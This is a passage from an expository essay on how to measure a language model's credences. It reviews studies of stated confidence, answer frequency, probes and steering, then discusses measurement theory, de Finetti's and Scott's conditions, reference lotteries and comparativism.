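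A model that repeats an error may be confidently wrong, so repetition alone does not show that frequency mismeasures credence. But the much higher scores for stated confidence suggest that the models had some doubts about their errors that were not apparent from their repeated answers. Three extra samples also measure frequency very coarsely, and more samples would probably have narrowed the difference in scores.

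### Stated probability

For stated probabilities, the natural bridge principle is that a model's credence is whatever number it gives. Keeling and Street reply that, because the model samples the number, it is partly luck whether a single report matches the credence. People's reports also vary around their real confidence. Asking many times and looking at where the numbers cluster can reduce the problem, but it only removes random variation. If fine-tuning has shifted the whole cluster from 10% to 30%, asking more times will give a more precise estimate of 30%.

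The confidence a model reports can depend on how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used three prompts to elicit confidence from five small Qwen2.5 models. One asked for a number from 0 to 100, and another for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. If all three measured the same confidence, they should rank the answers similarly, and Ghosh and colleagues had set a minimum correlation of 0.60 in advance. The number and the label correlated at 0.126, the label and the choice to answer or pass at 0.247, and the number and that choice at −0.069.

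Part of the reason is that about 87% of the models' numerical answers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to compare with anything else. Better models can give more stable numbers. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their request for confidence in the same answers, the numbers changed by only 4 to 8 percentage points on average.

Even recent frontier models sometimes state nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a task about the age of a text's author. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88, with a standard deviation of only 5.2. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between stated confidence and being right was 0.119, and three of the other models were significantly more confident when they were wrong. The stated number predicted which model had produced it much better than it predicted whether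 the answer was right. This is one unusual task, but it shows that a stated number can depend heavily on a model's general habits.

### Probe scores

Researchers usually train a probe on a network's activations for sentences they know to be true or false. The probe then gives a new sentence, such as "Clark will win", a score between 0 and 1. The bridge principle would be that this score measures the model's credence because the probe has located the model's own representation of confidence. That representation would have to meet something like Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions.

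The strongest objection is that the probe's training labels record what is true, not what the model believes. For easy facts the two mostly coincide, so the probe can succeed by using any information in the activations that correlates with truth. Hofweber and colleagues note that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, although the snow has no knowledge of animals. A network's activations could likewise carry information about the truth without the model having the corresponding beliefs.

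Cases where the model is wrong would settle whether a probe reads belief or truth. If the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that reads belief should give that statement a high score, and one that reads truth should give it a low score. But training with truth labels counts the high score as an error and adjusts the probe to avoid it.

The probe's score also may not be on the same scale as the model's confidence. If a model is nearly certain of every sentence in a group but only 70% of them are true, a well-calibrated probe could still give each one 0.7.

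Ghosh and colleagues avoided truth labels by training probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. This brings the probe closer to the model's own uncertainty. But in nine of eleven tests on factual questions, the probe did not beat a simple classifier given only the words of the question, when compared at the earliest layer where the probe worked. At that layer, the probe may have been detecting which kinds of question tend to produce disagreement.

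### How a model computes its stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied a network's internals as it stated its confidence, to find out where the number comes from. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. The model read a question, its own answer, a line break, and then a cue to give its confidence. It might work out its confidence only on reaching the cue, or it might assess the answer straight away, store the result and retrieve it later.

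They tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the network's activations as it runs. The pattern was the average activations for high-confidence answers minus the average for low-confidence answers. Adding it at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The same change one token later had no effect. This suggests that the network had already stored an assessment at the line break, before it reached the cue.

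The steering pattern might have carried information about particular answers instead of confidence, so Kumaran and colleagues also swapped activations between questions. When they replaced the line-break activations for a confident answer with those for an unconfident one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two confident answers did not produce this drop.

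In another experiment, with a shorter prompt, the researchers blocked the network from using particular earlier tokens when it wrote the number. Blocking the line break changed the output in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a neighbouring token used as a control. Blocking the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the network did not seem to be reassessing them at that point. The line break also mattered in a smaller Qwen model and in Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

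By changing the activations at the line break and keeping the text fixed, the researchers showed that these activations affected the stated confidence. A correlation alone could have arisen because both reflect how familiar the question is. Predicting stated confidence from activations was not enough to show an effect, since probes could also do so at positions where steering had no effect, including the token just after the line break.

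Steering still does not establish that the stored state is a credence, because the added pattern might make the model write higher numbers without making it more confident in the answer. A credence should also affect other behaviour, such as whether the model gives the answer at all.

The stored state also contained information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering the network just before it generated its answer had no effect on the confidence it later stated.

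### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* links models' confidence to their decisions to abstain. Four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. For GPT-4o, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence, measured from rescaled token probabilities, lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for these probabilities.

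The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. It abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. This effect is very large, but it partly results from how they constructed the steering pattern. They contrasted questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions where that preference was weak. The pattern may therefore represent a preference for answering as well as confidence in the answer.

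*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) separated the two more carefully. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing it would face a further decision. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Kumaran could then compare how well each kind of confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would choose to show it.

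In four models that do not reason at length before answering, token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale did. AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and from 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence. Stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness, typically by 0.13, while the difference for token probabilities was about 0.02.

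Kumaran then removed from the verbal ratings everything that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but identified right answers no better than chance (0.49). In the reverse test, the part of the token probabilities unrelated to the verbal ratings predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

Activations showed a similar split. Immediately after Gemma 4 31B answered, a probe could predict with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later stand by its answer, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran also steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence pattern unrelated to token probabilities, and steering towards low confidence made it abstain more often. This result is better evidence of a shared cause than the earlier steering experiment because the pattern came from activations recorded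 before any mention of abstaining.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of whether the answer is right. Stated confidence could still reflect a credence, since a credence can be badly wrong. If a model is mistakenly sure of some answers, its confidence in them will predict that it stands by them, but not that they are correct. Subtracting a more accurate measure would then leave the kind of remainder Kumaran found. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence.

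But readiness to commit also depends on how strongly the model is disposed to avoid errors. Two people who are both 60% confident that Clark will win may differ over whether to say so in public, because one minds being wrong more than the other. If stated confidence partly measures this caution, fine-tuning that makes a model more cautious could lower its stated confidence without changing its credences. Separating caution from credence would require changing the penalty for errors and checking whether the stated number changes too.

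The same pattern appeared in models that do reason at length. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Token probabilities are a weaker standard of comparison for these models, because much of their uncertainty is spread over the reasoning instead of the final answer. Kumaran could compare token probabilities with stated confidence in seven cases, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of them.

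### How closely the numbers agree

Stated confidence correlates only weakly with the other candidate numbers:

| Compared with stated confidence | Models and questions | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled token probability of the answer | Four models, four-option factual questions | about 0.3 to 0.4 | *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* |
| Six token-probability measures combined | Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.32 | Kumaran and colleagues |
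| Probe score | Small Qwen2.5 models, factual and mathematical questions | 0.086 | Ghosh and colleagues |

Two numbers can measure the same thing and still correlate weakly if both are unreliable, and stated confidence is very unreliable when a model writes "95%" after nearly every answer. Noise probably explains much of the weak correlation in the small Qwen models. It cannot explain Kumaran's results, because noise would not predict a later decision. At least in those models, stated confidence contains information that the token probabilities lack.

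Two measures can correlate strongly without agreeing about individual questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted each number to match the success rate in each combination of model and question set, the correlation between stated confidence and probe scores rose from 0.086 to 0.83. Most of the increase came from differences in difficulty between the sets, since both numbers were lower where the models did worse. Probe scores agreed better with answer frequency than with stated confidence, which is expected because the researchers had trained the probes to predict disagreement among the answers.

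No single number is always the most accurate, either. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three, answer frequency had the best Brier score (0.147), followed by the probe (0.152) and stated confidence (0.171). Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, but only because it stayed close to the average success rate of 28%, so it gave little information about any particular answer. By contrast, Meyer and colleagues found that on trivia, stated confidence was far better than answer frequency at separating right answers from wrong ones. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues used may be worse at reporting confidence. Ghosh and colleagues also measured answer frequency more finely, with ten samples per question to Meyer and colleagues' three.

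### Whether a model knows its own confidence better than an observer

People usually assume they know how confident they are in a way that others do not. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge privileged access. If a model had it, its stated probability could be better evidence of its confidence than an outsider's estimate, even if the outsider had read everything the model wrote.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Without any reasoning, its stated confidence on 270 questions was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to about 0.80. They then gave the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which estimated how likely DeepSeek-R1 was to settle on each of the answers it had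 considered. When the reasoning was about 3,400 tokens long, the uncertainty in GPT-4o-mini's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence (0.851).

Podolak and Verma's evidence does not establish their conclusion that the model has no hidden confidence to report and that its stated number only summarises the alternatives in its reasoning. The reader was about as good as the model at spotting errors, but their scores correlated at only 0.57, so they often ranked the answers differently. The instructions also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and one published example of its reasoning includes "I'm pretty confident about that". Remarks like this can reveal a lot about a person's confidence, but that does not mean the person had no confidence before making them.

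The conclusion also conflicts with a finding by Kumaran and colleagues, who prevented Gemma from reasoning in writing and still found a stored assessment of the answer in the model. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 in that setting. The two models may differ, or both may have a modest internal signal that written reasoning makes more accurate.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models predict their own correctness better than other models do. Llama3-70B, trained to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, from a different developer, predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

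This is good evidence that a model has little special insight into whether it is right, but it doesn't settle whether the model has privileged access to its own confidence. A geography teacher can predict better than her pupil whether the pupil's answer is correct, even though the pupil knows better how sure he feels. To show that a model has such access, its own report would have to predict its later behaviour, such as whether it will stand by its answer, better than an observer can.

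In Kumaran's results, stated confidence on two scales and token probabilities together predicted Gemma 4's later decisions with an AUROC of about 0.82, while the probe on its activations reached 0.94. At least in this case, the activations contained information about what the model would do that its stated confidence did not fully convey.

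## What measurement theory lets a number mean

A thermometer that reads 20 and one that reads 68 agree if the first uses Celsius and the second Fahrenheit. A model's stated probability and its token probability might also differ only in scale, as might the probabilities it states before and after fine-tuning. To find out whether they do, we need to know which features of a number describe the thing it measures and which come from the choice of scale. The representational theory of measurement is a general account of that difference.

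### How numbers stand for relations

A two-metre table is longer than a chair and exactly as long as two one-metre rods laid end to end, whether or not anyone assigns it a number. To measure length, we assign numbers to objects so that relations among the numbers match these relations among the objects. The table therefore gets a larger number than the chair, and its number is the sum of the numbers for the two rods.

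*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) divides the subject into two problems. The first is to justify using numbers at all. A representation theorem does this by proving that if the relations among the objects meet certain conditions, at least one assignment of numbers matches them. The second is to work out which other assignments match equally well, which a uniqueness theorem does. The features that all the matching assignments share describe the objects, and the rest are conventions.

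*The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott, 2024) uses as an example one of the simplest representation theorems, which concerns a bare ranking. If the relation "at least as long as" is transitive on a finite collection of objects, and holds in at least one direction between any two of them, then some assignment of numbers matches it. For instance, we can give each object the number of objects in the collection that it is at least as long as. Five objects of different lengths would get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. But 1, 10, 11, 500 and 501 would match the ranking just as well, so only the order of these numbers is meaningful.

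Laying objects end to end gives the numbers a second relation to match. It behaves much as addition does: the result does not depend on the order or grouping of the objects, and if one object is longer than another, it stays longer when we extend both by the same rod. If these conditions hold and there are enough objects, we can assign numbers so that the number for two objects laid end to end is the sum of their separate numbers. We are then free to choose only the unit, so a table that is twice as long as a rod in metres is also twice as long in feet.

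### Four kinds of scale

Suppes and Zinnes compare the statement that the novelist Stendhal weighed 150 on 2 September 1839 with the statement that he weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen on another date. The first has no clear meaning until we know the unit, but the second is equally true or false in pounds and kilograms. Differences of this sort give the usual classification of scales, which Elliott traces to a 1946 paper by Stevens:

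| Scale | Permitted changes to the numbers | What they preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Order | A bare ranking by length |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Ratios of differences | Temperature in °C or °F |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Ratios | Length, mass |
| Absolute | None | Everything | The number of people in a room |

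It is easy to read too much into a number such as a temperature. Elliott notes that the highest temperature on record in Australia, 50.7 °C, is more than double the Antarctic record of 19.8 °C. In Fahrenheit the two records are about 123 and 68, and the first is less than double the second, so the ratio depends on the scale. But the Australian record is almost exactly halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water on both scales, so that comparison describes the temperatures themselves.

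The rule in the election example, new = 0.25 + 0.5 × old, is a change of the interval kind. The gap between Clark and "Adams or Baker" was three times the gap between Baker and Adams both before fine-tuning (30 points against 10) and afterwards (15 against 5). The rule does not preserve ratios between the numbers themselves, since Baker's number was twice Adams's before fine-tuning and is only a sixth larger after it. If confidence were like everyday temperature, both columns could be equally good measures of the same state. If it were like length, with a fixed zero and meaningful ratios, they could not both be ordinary measures of it. We have to look at the relations among credences to decide which it resembles.

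### De Finetti's conditions on a confidence ranking

Suppose we know an agent's confidence ranking. We can write X ≽ Y if the agent is at least as confident in X as in Y, X ≻ Y if it is more confident in X, and X ∼ Y if it is equally confident in both. Konek explains in *Comparative Probabilities* that behaviourists such as Bruno de Finetti and Savage take X ≻ Y to mean, roughly, that the agent would rather have a dollar bet on X than a dollar bet on Y. Other philosophers take it to be a judgement that helps to explain such preferences. The mathematics is the same on both readings, and it doesn't specify how to discover the ranking. For a language model, we might use direct comparisons or choices between bets.

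De Finetti proposed the five conditions below, where Ω is a proposition that is certain to be true, ∅ is a contradiction, X ∪ Y means "X or Y", and X ∩ Y means "X and Y".

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Non-triviality | A certainty ranks above a contradiction | Ω ≻ ∅ |
| Non-negativity | Nothing ranks below a contradiction | X ≽ ∅ |
| Transitivity | The ranking contains no cycles | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
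| Totality | The ranking covers every pair | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Quasi-additivity | Adding the same exclusive alternative to two propositions does not change their order | Whenever Z excludes both X and Y (X ∩ Z = ∅ and Y ∩ Z = ∅), X ∪ Z ≽ Y ∪ Z exactly when X ≽ Y |

The last condition matters most. An agent that ranks Baker above Adams must also rank "Baker or Clark" above "Adams or Clark", much as the longer of two rods stays longer when we extend both by the same amount.

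A probability function *p* agrees with a ranking if it gives higher-ranked propositions higher numbers and equally ranked propositions equal numbers, so that X ≽ Y if and only if p(X) ≥ p(Y). Any ranking that has an agreeing probability function satisfies all five conditions. De Finetti conjectured the converse, that any ranking that satisfies the five conditions has an agreeing probability function.

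### Why the conditions are not enough

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved the conjecture in 1959 with a ranking over five possibilities. We can think of these as five horses, *a* to *e*, in a race that exactly one of them will win. The ranking includes these comparisons:

1. *d* ≻ *a* or *c*
2. *b* or *c* ≻ *a* or *d*
3. *a* or *e* ≻ *c* or *d*
4. *a*, *c* or *d* ≻ *b* or *e*

We can build such a ranking by giving the horses 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20 points respectively and ranking every group by its total. Each comparison in the list is then a tie. For example, *d* has 11 points, and so do *a* and *c* together. We break the four ties as the list requires. If adding the same horses to both sides of one of these ties produces another tie, we break that one in the same direction. The result satisfies quasi-additivity because adding the same horses to both sides doesn't change which side ranks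 higher. It satisfies transitivity because no total belongs to more than two groups, so breaking ties cannot create a cycle.

Yet no probability function agrees with this ranking. As Konek shows, an agreeing function would have to satisfy the first three comparisons as inequalities:

p(d) > p(a) + p(c)

p(b) + p(c) > p(a) + p(d)

p(a) + p(e) > p(c) + p(d)

Adding the first three comparisons gives all five probabilities on the left, and two each of p(a), p(c) and p(d) on the right. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves p(b) + p(e) > p(a) + p(c) + p(d), but the fourth comparison requires the opposite.

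In 1964, Dana Scott published a stronger condition that closes the gap. It applies to two lists of propositions, X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ, that must contain the same number of truths whatever happens. If the agent ranks each Xᵢ at least as high as Yᵢ, it must rank Xᵢ and Yᵢ equally for every i. Otherwise it would favour the first list overall, although neither list can contain more truths.

The horse race violates this condition. If the first list contains the left-hand sides of the four comparisons and the second contains the right-hand sides, then each list contains two truths when *a*, *c* or *d* wins and one when *b* or *e* wins. Yet the ranking puts every proposition in the first list above its partner in the second.

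Scott proved that a ranking of finitely many propositions has an agreeing probability function if and only if it satisfies his condition along with non-triviality, non-negativity and totality. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had already given an exact answer, but theirs added an infinite set of "cancellation" conditions to de Finetti's, as Conder and Slinko describe in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. In practice, a researcher can turn each comparison into an inequality, as with the horses, and have a computer check whether any probabilities satisfy all the inequalities.

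### The transformation argument

Even if a probability function agrees with a ranking, it may seem that only the order of its numbers can mean anything. In *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief*, Elliott (2020) calls the reasoning behind this the transformation argument and illustrates it with a die. Sally is more confident that she will roll at least a 2 than that she will roll a 1. A probability function that agrees with her ranking gives these propositions 5/6 and 1/6, so she seems to be five times as confident in the first. But squaring all the probabilities preserves their order and gives 25/36 and 1/36, so the first is now 25 times the second. Since any order-preserving change fits the ranking equally well, the argument goes, "five times as confident" reflects only our choice of numbers.

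The argument implies that the two columns in the election example describe the model's confidence equally well, because both give the same ranking. It would therefore be meaningless to ask whether the model's credence in Adams was really 10% or 30%.

Elliott thinks the argument is wrong, because a parallel argument about length would be wrong. We can replace every length in metres by its square without changing the order, but this does not make "five times as long" meaningless. The phrase means that five separate objects, each as long as the shorter one, would match the longer one if laid end to end. Elliott calls these objects length-duplicates. This explanation uses no measurements, so changing the scale cannot affect whether one object is five times as long as another.

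We can even represent this fact without using ratios. In his later book, Elliott invents a unit called the schmeter, for a scale on which laying objects end to end corresponds to multiplying their numbers. One metre is 2 schmeters, two metres is 4 and four metres is 16. If one object is twice as long as another, its number in schmeters is the square of the other's. The scale is inconvenient, but it accurately represents the relation we call "twice as long".

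The transformation argument therefore mistakes ratio information for a property of the numbers, when it is a property of the relations they represent. An order-preserving change can turn a ratio of 5 into a ratio of 25, but we can compensate by changing the rule for combining numbers. The argument would be sound if we had only a ranking of items, with no other relations among them. For example, we could say nothing about the ratios between the five objects' lengths until we began to lay the objects end to end.

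### Exclusive propositions in the place of lengths

Credences can carry the same kind of information because propositions also combine. Joining two mutually exclusive propositions with "or" is like laying two objects end to end. Suppose Sally ranks all six faces of a die as equally likely. The outcomes 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are then what Elliott calls confidence-duplicates of rolling a 1. These five outcomes exclude each other and together make up "at least a 2", so her ranking alone gives meaning to the claim that she is five times as confident of rolling at least a 2 as of rolling a 1.

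Any numbers in the right order would be enough to rank propositions by confidence. We use probability functions because they also represent "or" between exclusive propositions as addition, which lets us use ordinary arithmetic to draw conclusions about confidence.

How we combine things is partly a convention too. Elliott points out that we could combine two lengths by making them the short sides of a right-angled triangle and taking the long side as the result. Lengths of 3 and 4 would then make 5, and the squares of the lengths would add up instead (9 + 16 = 25). But the way we combine things has to be natural. Otherwise, we could invent one to fit any set of numbers, and we would learn nothing from the fit. Joining exclusive propositions with "or" is at least as natural as putting rods end to end.

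Elliott regards this as an account of how, given strong assumptions, a ranking could carry information about ratios. He denies that the ranking captures everything about an agent's confidence.

### The election numbers as a change of scale

Before fine-tuning, the model gives 0.10 for Adams, 0.20 for Baker and 0.30 for "Adams or Baker", so the first two numbers add up to the third. After fine-tuning it gives 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, which no longer add up in this way. Undoing the rule restores additivity because it recovers the original numbers.

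The new numbers do follow a combination rule of their own. To get the number for "Adams or Baker", add the two separate numbers and subtract 0.25:

0.30 + 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.40

This works for any two exclusive claims, because each new number includes an extra 0.25 and the combined claim should include it only once. The second column could therefore relate to the first as schmeters relate to metres. On the new scale, a contradiction gets 0.25 and a certainty gets 0.75. If the model uses the new scale, reading its "30%" as an ordinary percentage is the same mistake as reading 4 schmeters as 4 metres.

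Because the new numbers are not additive, they are not probabilities on the usual scale. The model's credences may still be coherent, since coherent credences reported on an unusual scale would produce the same numbers. Researchers could look for such a scale by asking about a certainty and an impossibility. If the model states 75% when asked whether some candidate will win, and 25% when asked whether Adams will both win and lose, the rule applies across the whole range. If it states 100% and 0%, this rule does not hold throughout, although another order-preserving rule might.

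### Why four claims do not fix the numbers

Undoing the rule requires knowing the rule. If all we have is the ranking of the four claims, with Clark first, then "Adams or Baker", Baker and Adams, many probability functions agree with it. Here are three:

| Claim | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams wins | 10% | 4% | 24% |
| Baker wins | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Adams or Baker wins | 30% | 44% | 49% |
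| Clark wins | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Someone else wins | 10% | 6% | 0% |

The ranking does put some limits on the numbers. "Adams or Baker" ranks below Clark, and the two exclude each other, so the probability of "Adams or Baker" must be less than 50%. Adams ranks below Baker, so Adams must have less than half of that probability. If Adams ranks above a contradiction, a probability function that agrees with the ranking can give Adams any value above 0 and below 25%. The 30% that the model states after fine-tuning is therefore too high to agree with the ranking.

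More comparisons would narrow the range. Suppose the model also ranks "someone else wins" level with Adams, and Baker level with "Adams or someone else". Baker is then twice as likely to win as Adams, and the total for everyone except Clark is four times Adams's probability. But if Clark still ranks above all the others combined, we learn only that their total is under 50% and Adams's probability is under 12.5%, because no combination of the others is likely enough to match Clark.

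The ranking fixes every number only if it has enough ties of the right kind. One condition that ensures this, solvability, requires that whenever P ranks at least as high as Q, there is some R such that "Q or R" is tied with P. Elliott notes that this is very restrictive when there are finitely many possibilities, because all the basic possibilities must then be tied, except any that are tied with a contradiction. A ranking of the outcomes of a fair die would meet this condition, but a ranking of the possible winners of an election rarely would.

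He also describes a less demanding condition. Suppose there are four exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true. The first ranks equal with the other three combined, so its probability is 1/2. The second ranks equal with the last two combined, so it gets half of what remains, 1/4. The last two rank equal with each other, so they get 1/8 each. Each tie splits a known probability into equal parts, starting from certainty, which has probability 1. *Axioms for Unique Subjective Probability on Finite Sets* (1989) discusses three other sets of axioms that also guarantee a single probability function that agrees with the ranking.

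"Single" here means that only one *probability* function agrees with the ranking. The squares of its values would also agree with the ranking, but they would not be additive. We could also call certainty 100 instead of 1. The ranking does determine that the second possibility in Elliott's example is a quarter of the way to certainty on an additive scale.

### Measuring a credence with a reference lottery

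Few real questions come with such ties, but we can add them. If one ball is drawn at random from an urn of 100, some of them red, the model can compare "A red ball comes out" with "Adams wins", and we can set the chance of red by changing the number of red balls. An event of known chance used this way is called a reference lottery. It works like a ruler, which lets us measure a table without laying other tables end to end.

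If the model is certain that exactly one of the 100 balls will be drawn and ranks them all as equally likely, any probability function that agrees with its ranking must give each ball 1/100. The probability of drawing one of the ten red balls is therefore 10/100. If the model ranks "Adams wins" as just as likely as drawing a red ball, the function must give both the same number. The model's credence in Adams winning is then 0.10, even if it writes "30%" when asked for a probability.

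A researcher can find the matching number of red balls, to within one ball, in at most seven questions. She starts with 50 red balls and asks the model which is more likely, drawing a red ball or a win for Adams. If the model chooses the red ball, she asks again with 25, and she keeps halving the remaining range in this way. If the model ranks a win for Adams as more likely than drawing a red ball when there are nine, but less likely when there are ten, its credence lies between 0.09 and 0.10. An urn with 1,000 balls would give a narrower range.

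The researcher could also offer the model a choice between a prize if Adams wins and the same prize if a red ball comes out. Because the prize is the same, how much the model values it does not matter, so long as the model wants it. This version suits a behaviourist, but it brings back Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about whether a model cares about such prizes at all.

The lottery can separate two cases that look identical if we only rank the four election claims:

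| Claim | Stated after fine-tuning | Matching red balls if only the scale changed | Matching red balls if the credences moved with the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams wins | 30% | 10 | 30 |
| Baker wins | 35% | 20 | 35 |
| Adams or Baker wins | 40% | 30 | 40 |
| Clark wins | 55% | 60 | 55 |

The claims have the same order in both cases, but only the second changes their positions relative to the lottery. No probability function agrees with the second ranking, because "Adams or Baker" matches 40 balls when it should match 65.

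This method assumes that the model's credences match the lottery's chances, so that its credence in drawing one of ten red balls out of 100 is 0.10. If fine-tuning had made the model less confident about everything, including lotteries, its credence in drawing a red ball might have risen to 0.30 along with its credence in Adams. The model would still rank the two as equally likely, and the method would still return 0.10. Researchers can test part of the assumption by asking the model whether ball 17 is more likely to be drawn than ball 62, and whether drawing a red ball is as likely as a certainty when all 100 balls are red. But these checks would not detect a change that affected credences evenly across the whole ranking, and philosophers disagree about whether such a change would be a real change in confidence.

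The answers might also depend on the stated numbers. A model could work out that it would write "30%" for Adams, convert ten balls out of 100 into "10%", and then call Adams more likely because 30 is greater than 10. The lottery would then measure the model's reporting habits again. The lottery provides separate evidence only if the model can compare the two events without first assigning a number to Adams, and only if its comparisons come close enough to satisfying Scott's condition, which experiments would have to test.

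## Whether comparisons settle the whole credal state

Comparativists hold that degrees of belief reduce to a ranking of propositions by confidence, so two agents with the same ranking have the same credal state. If fine-tuning left a model's whole ranking unchanged, including where it ranks propositions about lotteries, they would say that its credences had not changed. Their critics think that two agents could rank everything alike and still bet differently because they differ in how confident they are.

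### The case for comparativism

The mathematician B. O. Koopman, in a 1940 passage that Elliott quotes, calls a numerical degree of belief "a mathematical construct" derived from comparisons under very special conditions. De Finetti had taken a similar approach in 1931. Stefánsson (2016) argued that comparative beliefs, unlike numerical degrees of belief, are psychologically real. *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism* (Stefánsson 2017) describes comparativists as treating the numbers as a useful fiction.

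Comparisons seem to come more easily than numbers. Someone can be more confident of finding good coffee in Melbourne than in Sydney without having a probability for either city. Sometimes people lack even a comparison. In Konek's example, a person has no view on whether copper is more likely to exceed one price than nickel is to exceed another. Assigning her a precise credence in each would attribute to her a comparison she does not make, but a ranking can leave the pair out.

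Comparativists explain ratios such as "three times as confident" by counting confidence-duplicates, as with the faces of Sally's die. Stefánsson's version assumes that every proposition the agent has any confidence in ranks level with some group of equally likely alternatives, such as tickets in a fair lottery. If Clark's victory matches 60 tickets and Baker's matches 20, the agent is three times as confident in Clark's victory as in Baker's. The philosopher Frank Ramsey similarly wrote in 1929 that to believe something to degree 2/3 is to be as confident in it as in "P or Q" when P, Q and R seem equally likely and exactly one of them is true.

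This account is appealingly simple and needs no information about what the agent wants. But it needs an orderly ranking, which people often lack. In a well-known experiment, many people judged that a woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, and no probability function fits that judgment. In *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism*, Elliott builds Ramsey's remark into a theory that demands less of the ranking, but he argues elsewhere that even these weaker demands rule out rankings like the one in the Linda experiment.

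### An agent with two live possibilities

Elliott also argues that some differences in confidence do not affect the ranking. He imagines Sally, a perfectly rational agent who has ruled out all but two complete descriptions of the world, *w*₁ and *w*₂. She is much more confident in *w*₁ than in *w*₂. Her friend Bob has ruled out all but the same two, but he is only slightly more confident in *w*₁.

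Sally and Bob both rank a certainty first, then *w*₁, then *w*₂, then a contradiction. Any credence in *w*₁ between 50% and 100% fits this ranking, so the ranking cannot distinguish Sally's 99%, say, from Bob's 51%. Confidence-duplicates cannot help either, because there are no other propositions between certainty and contradiction to serve as duplicates.

A comparativist can reply that Sally and Bob do not really differ. Saying that someone is "much more confident" may be a mistake when the ranking does not support it, just as it is a mistake to say that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C. Those who accept imprecise credences can say that Sally and Bob are both more than 50% confident in *w*₁, and that there is no further fact about how much more.

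This reply is reasonable. The example proves little by itself because it relies on the intuition that Sally and Bob differ, which a comparativist has a principled reason to distrust. Elliott therefore looks for a case in which the extra information about confidence helps to explain something.

### Bets that reverse while the ranking stays fixed

Suppose Sally is certain that one of three teams, A₁, A₂ and A₃, will win a tournament. She thinks A₃ is exactly as likely to win as the other two combined, and A₂ is more likely to win than A₁. Her credence in A₃ must then be 50%. On Monday she gives A₁ 10% and A₂ 40%. On Tuesday she gives them 20% and 30%, but her ranking of all the possible outcomes stays the same.

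On each day she can accept or decline a bet:

| | A₁ wins | A₂ wins | A₃ wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −$20 | $10 | $10 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $10 |

If she values money in proportion to the amount, the expected values are:

Accept on Monday: 0.1 × (−20) + 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = $7

Accept on Tuesday: 0.2 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = $4

Decline on either day: 0.5 × 10 = $5

So Sally accepts on Monday and declines on Tuesday. In general, accepting is worth 10 × [p(A₂) − 2 × p(A₁)] dollars more than declining. She should therefore accept exactly when her credence in A₂ is more than twice her credence in A₁, which here means when her credence in A₂ is above 1/3. The ranking does not determine whether her credence in A₂ is that high.

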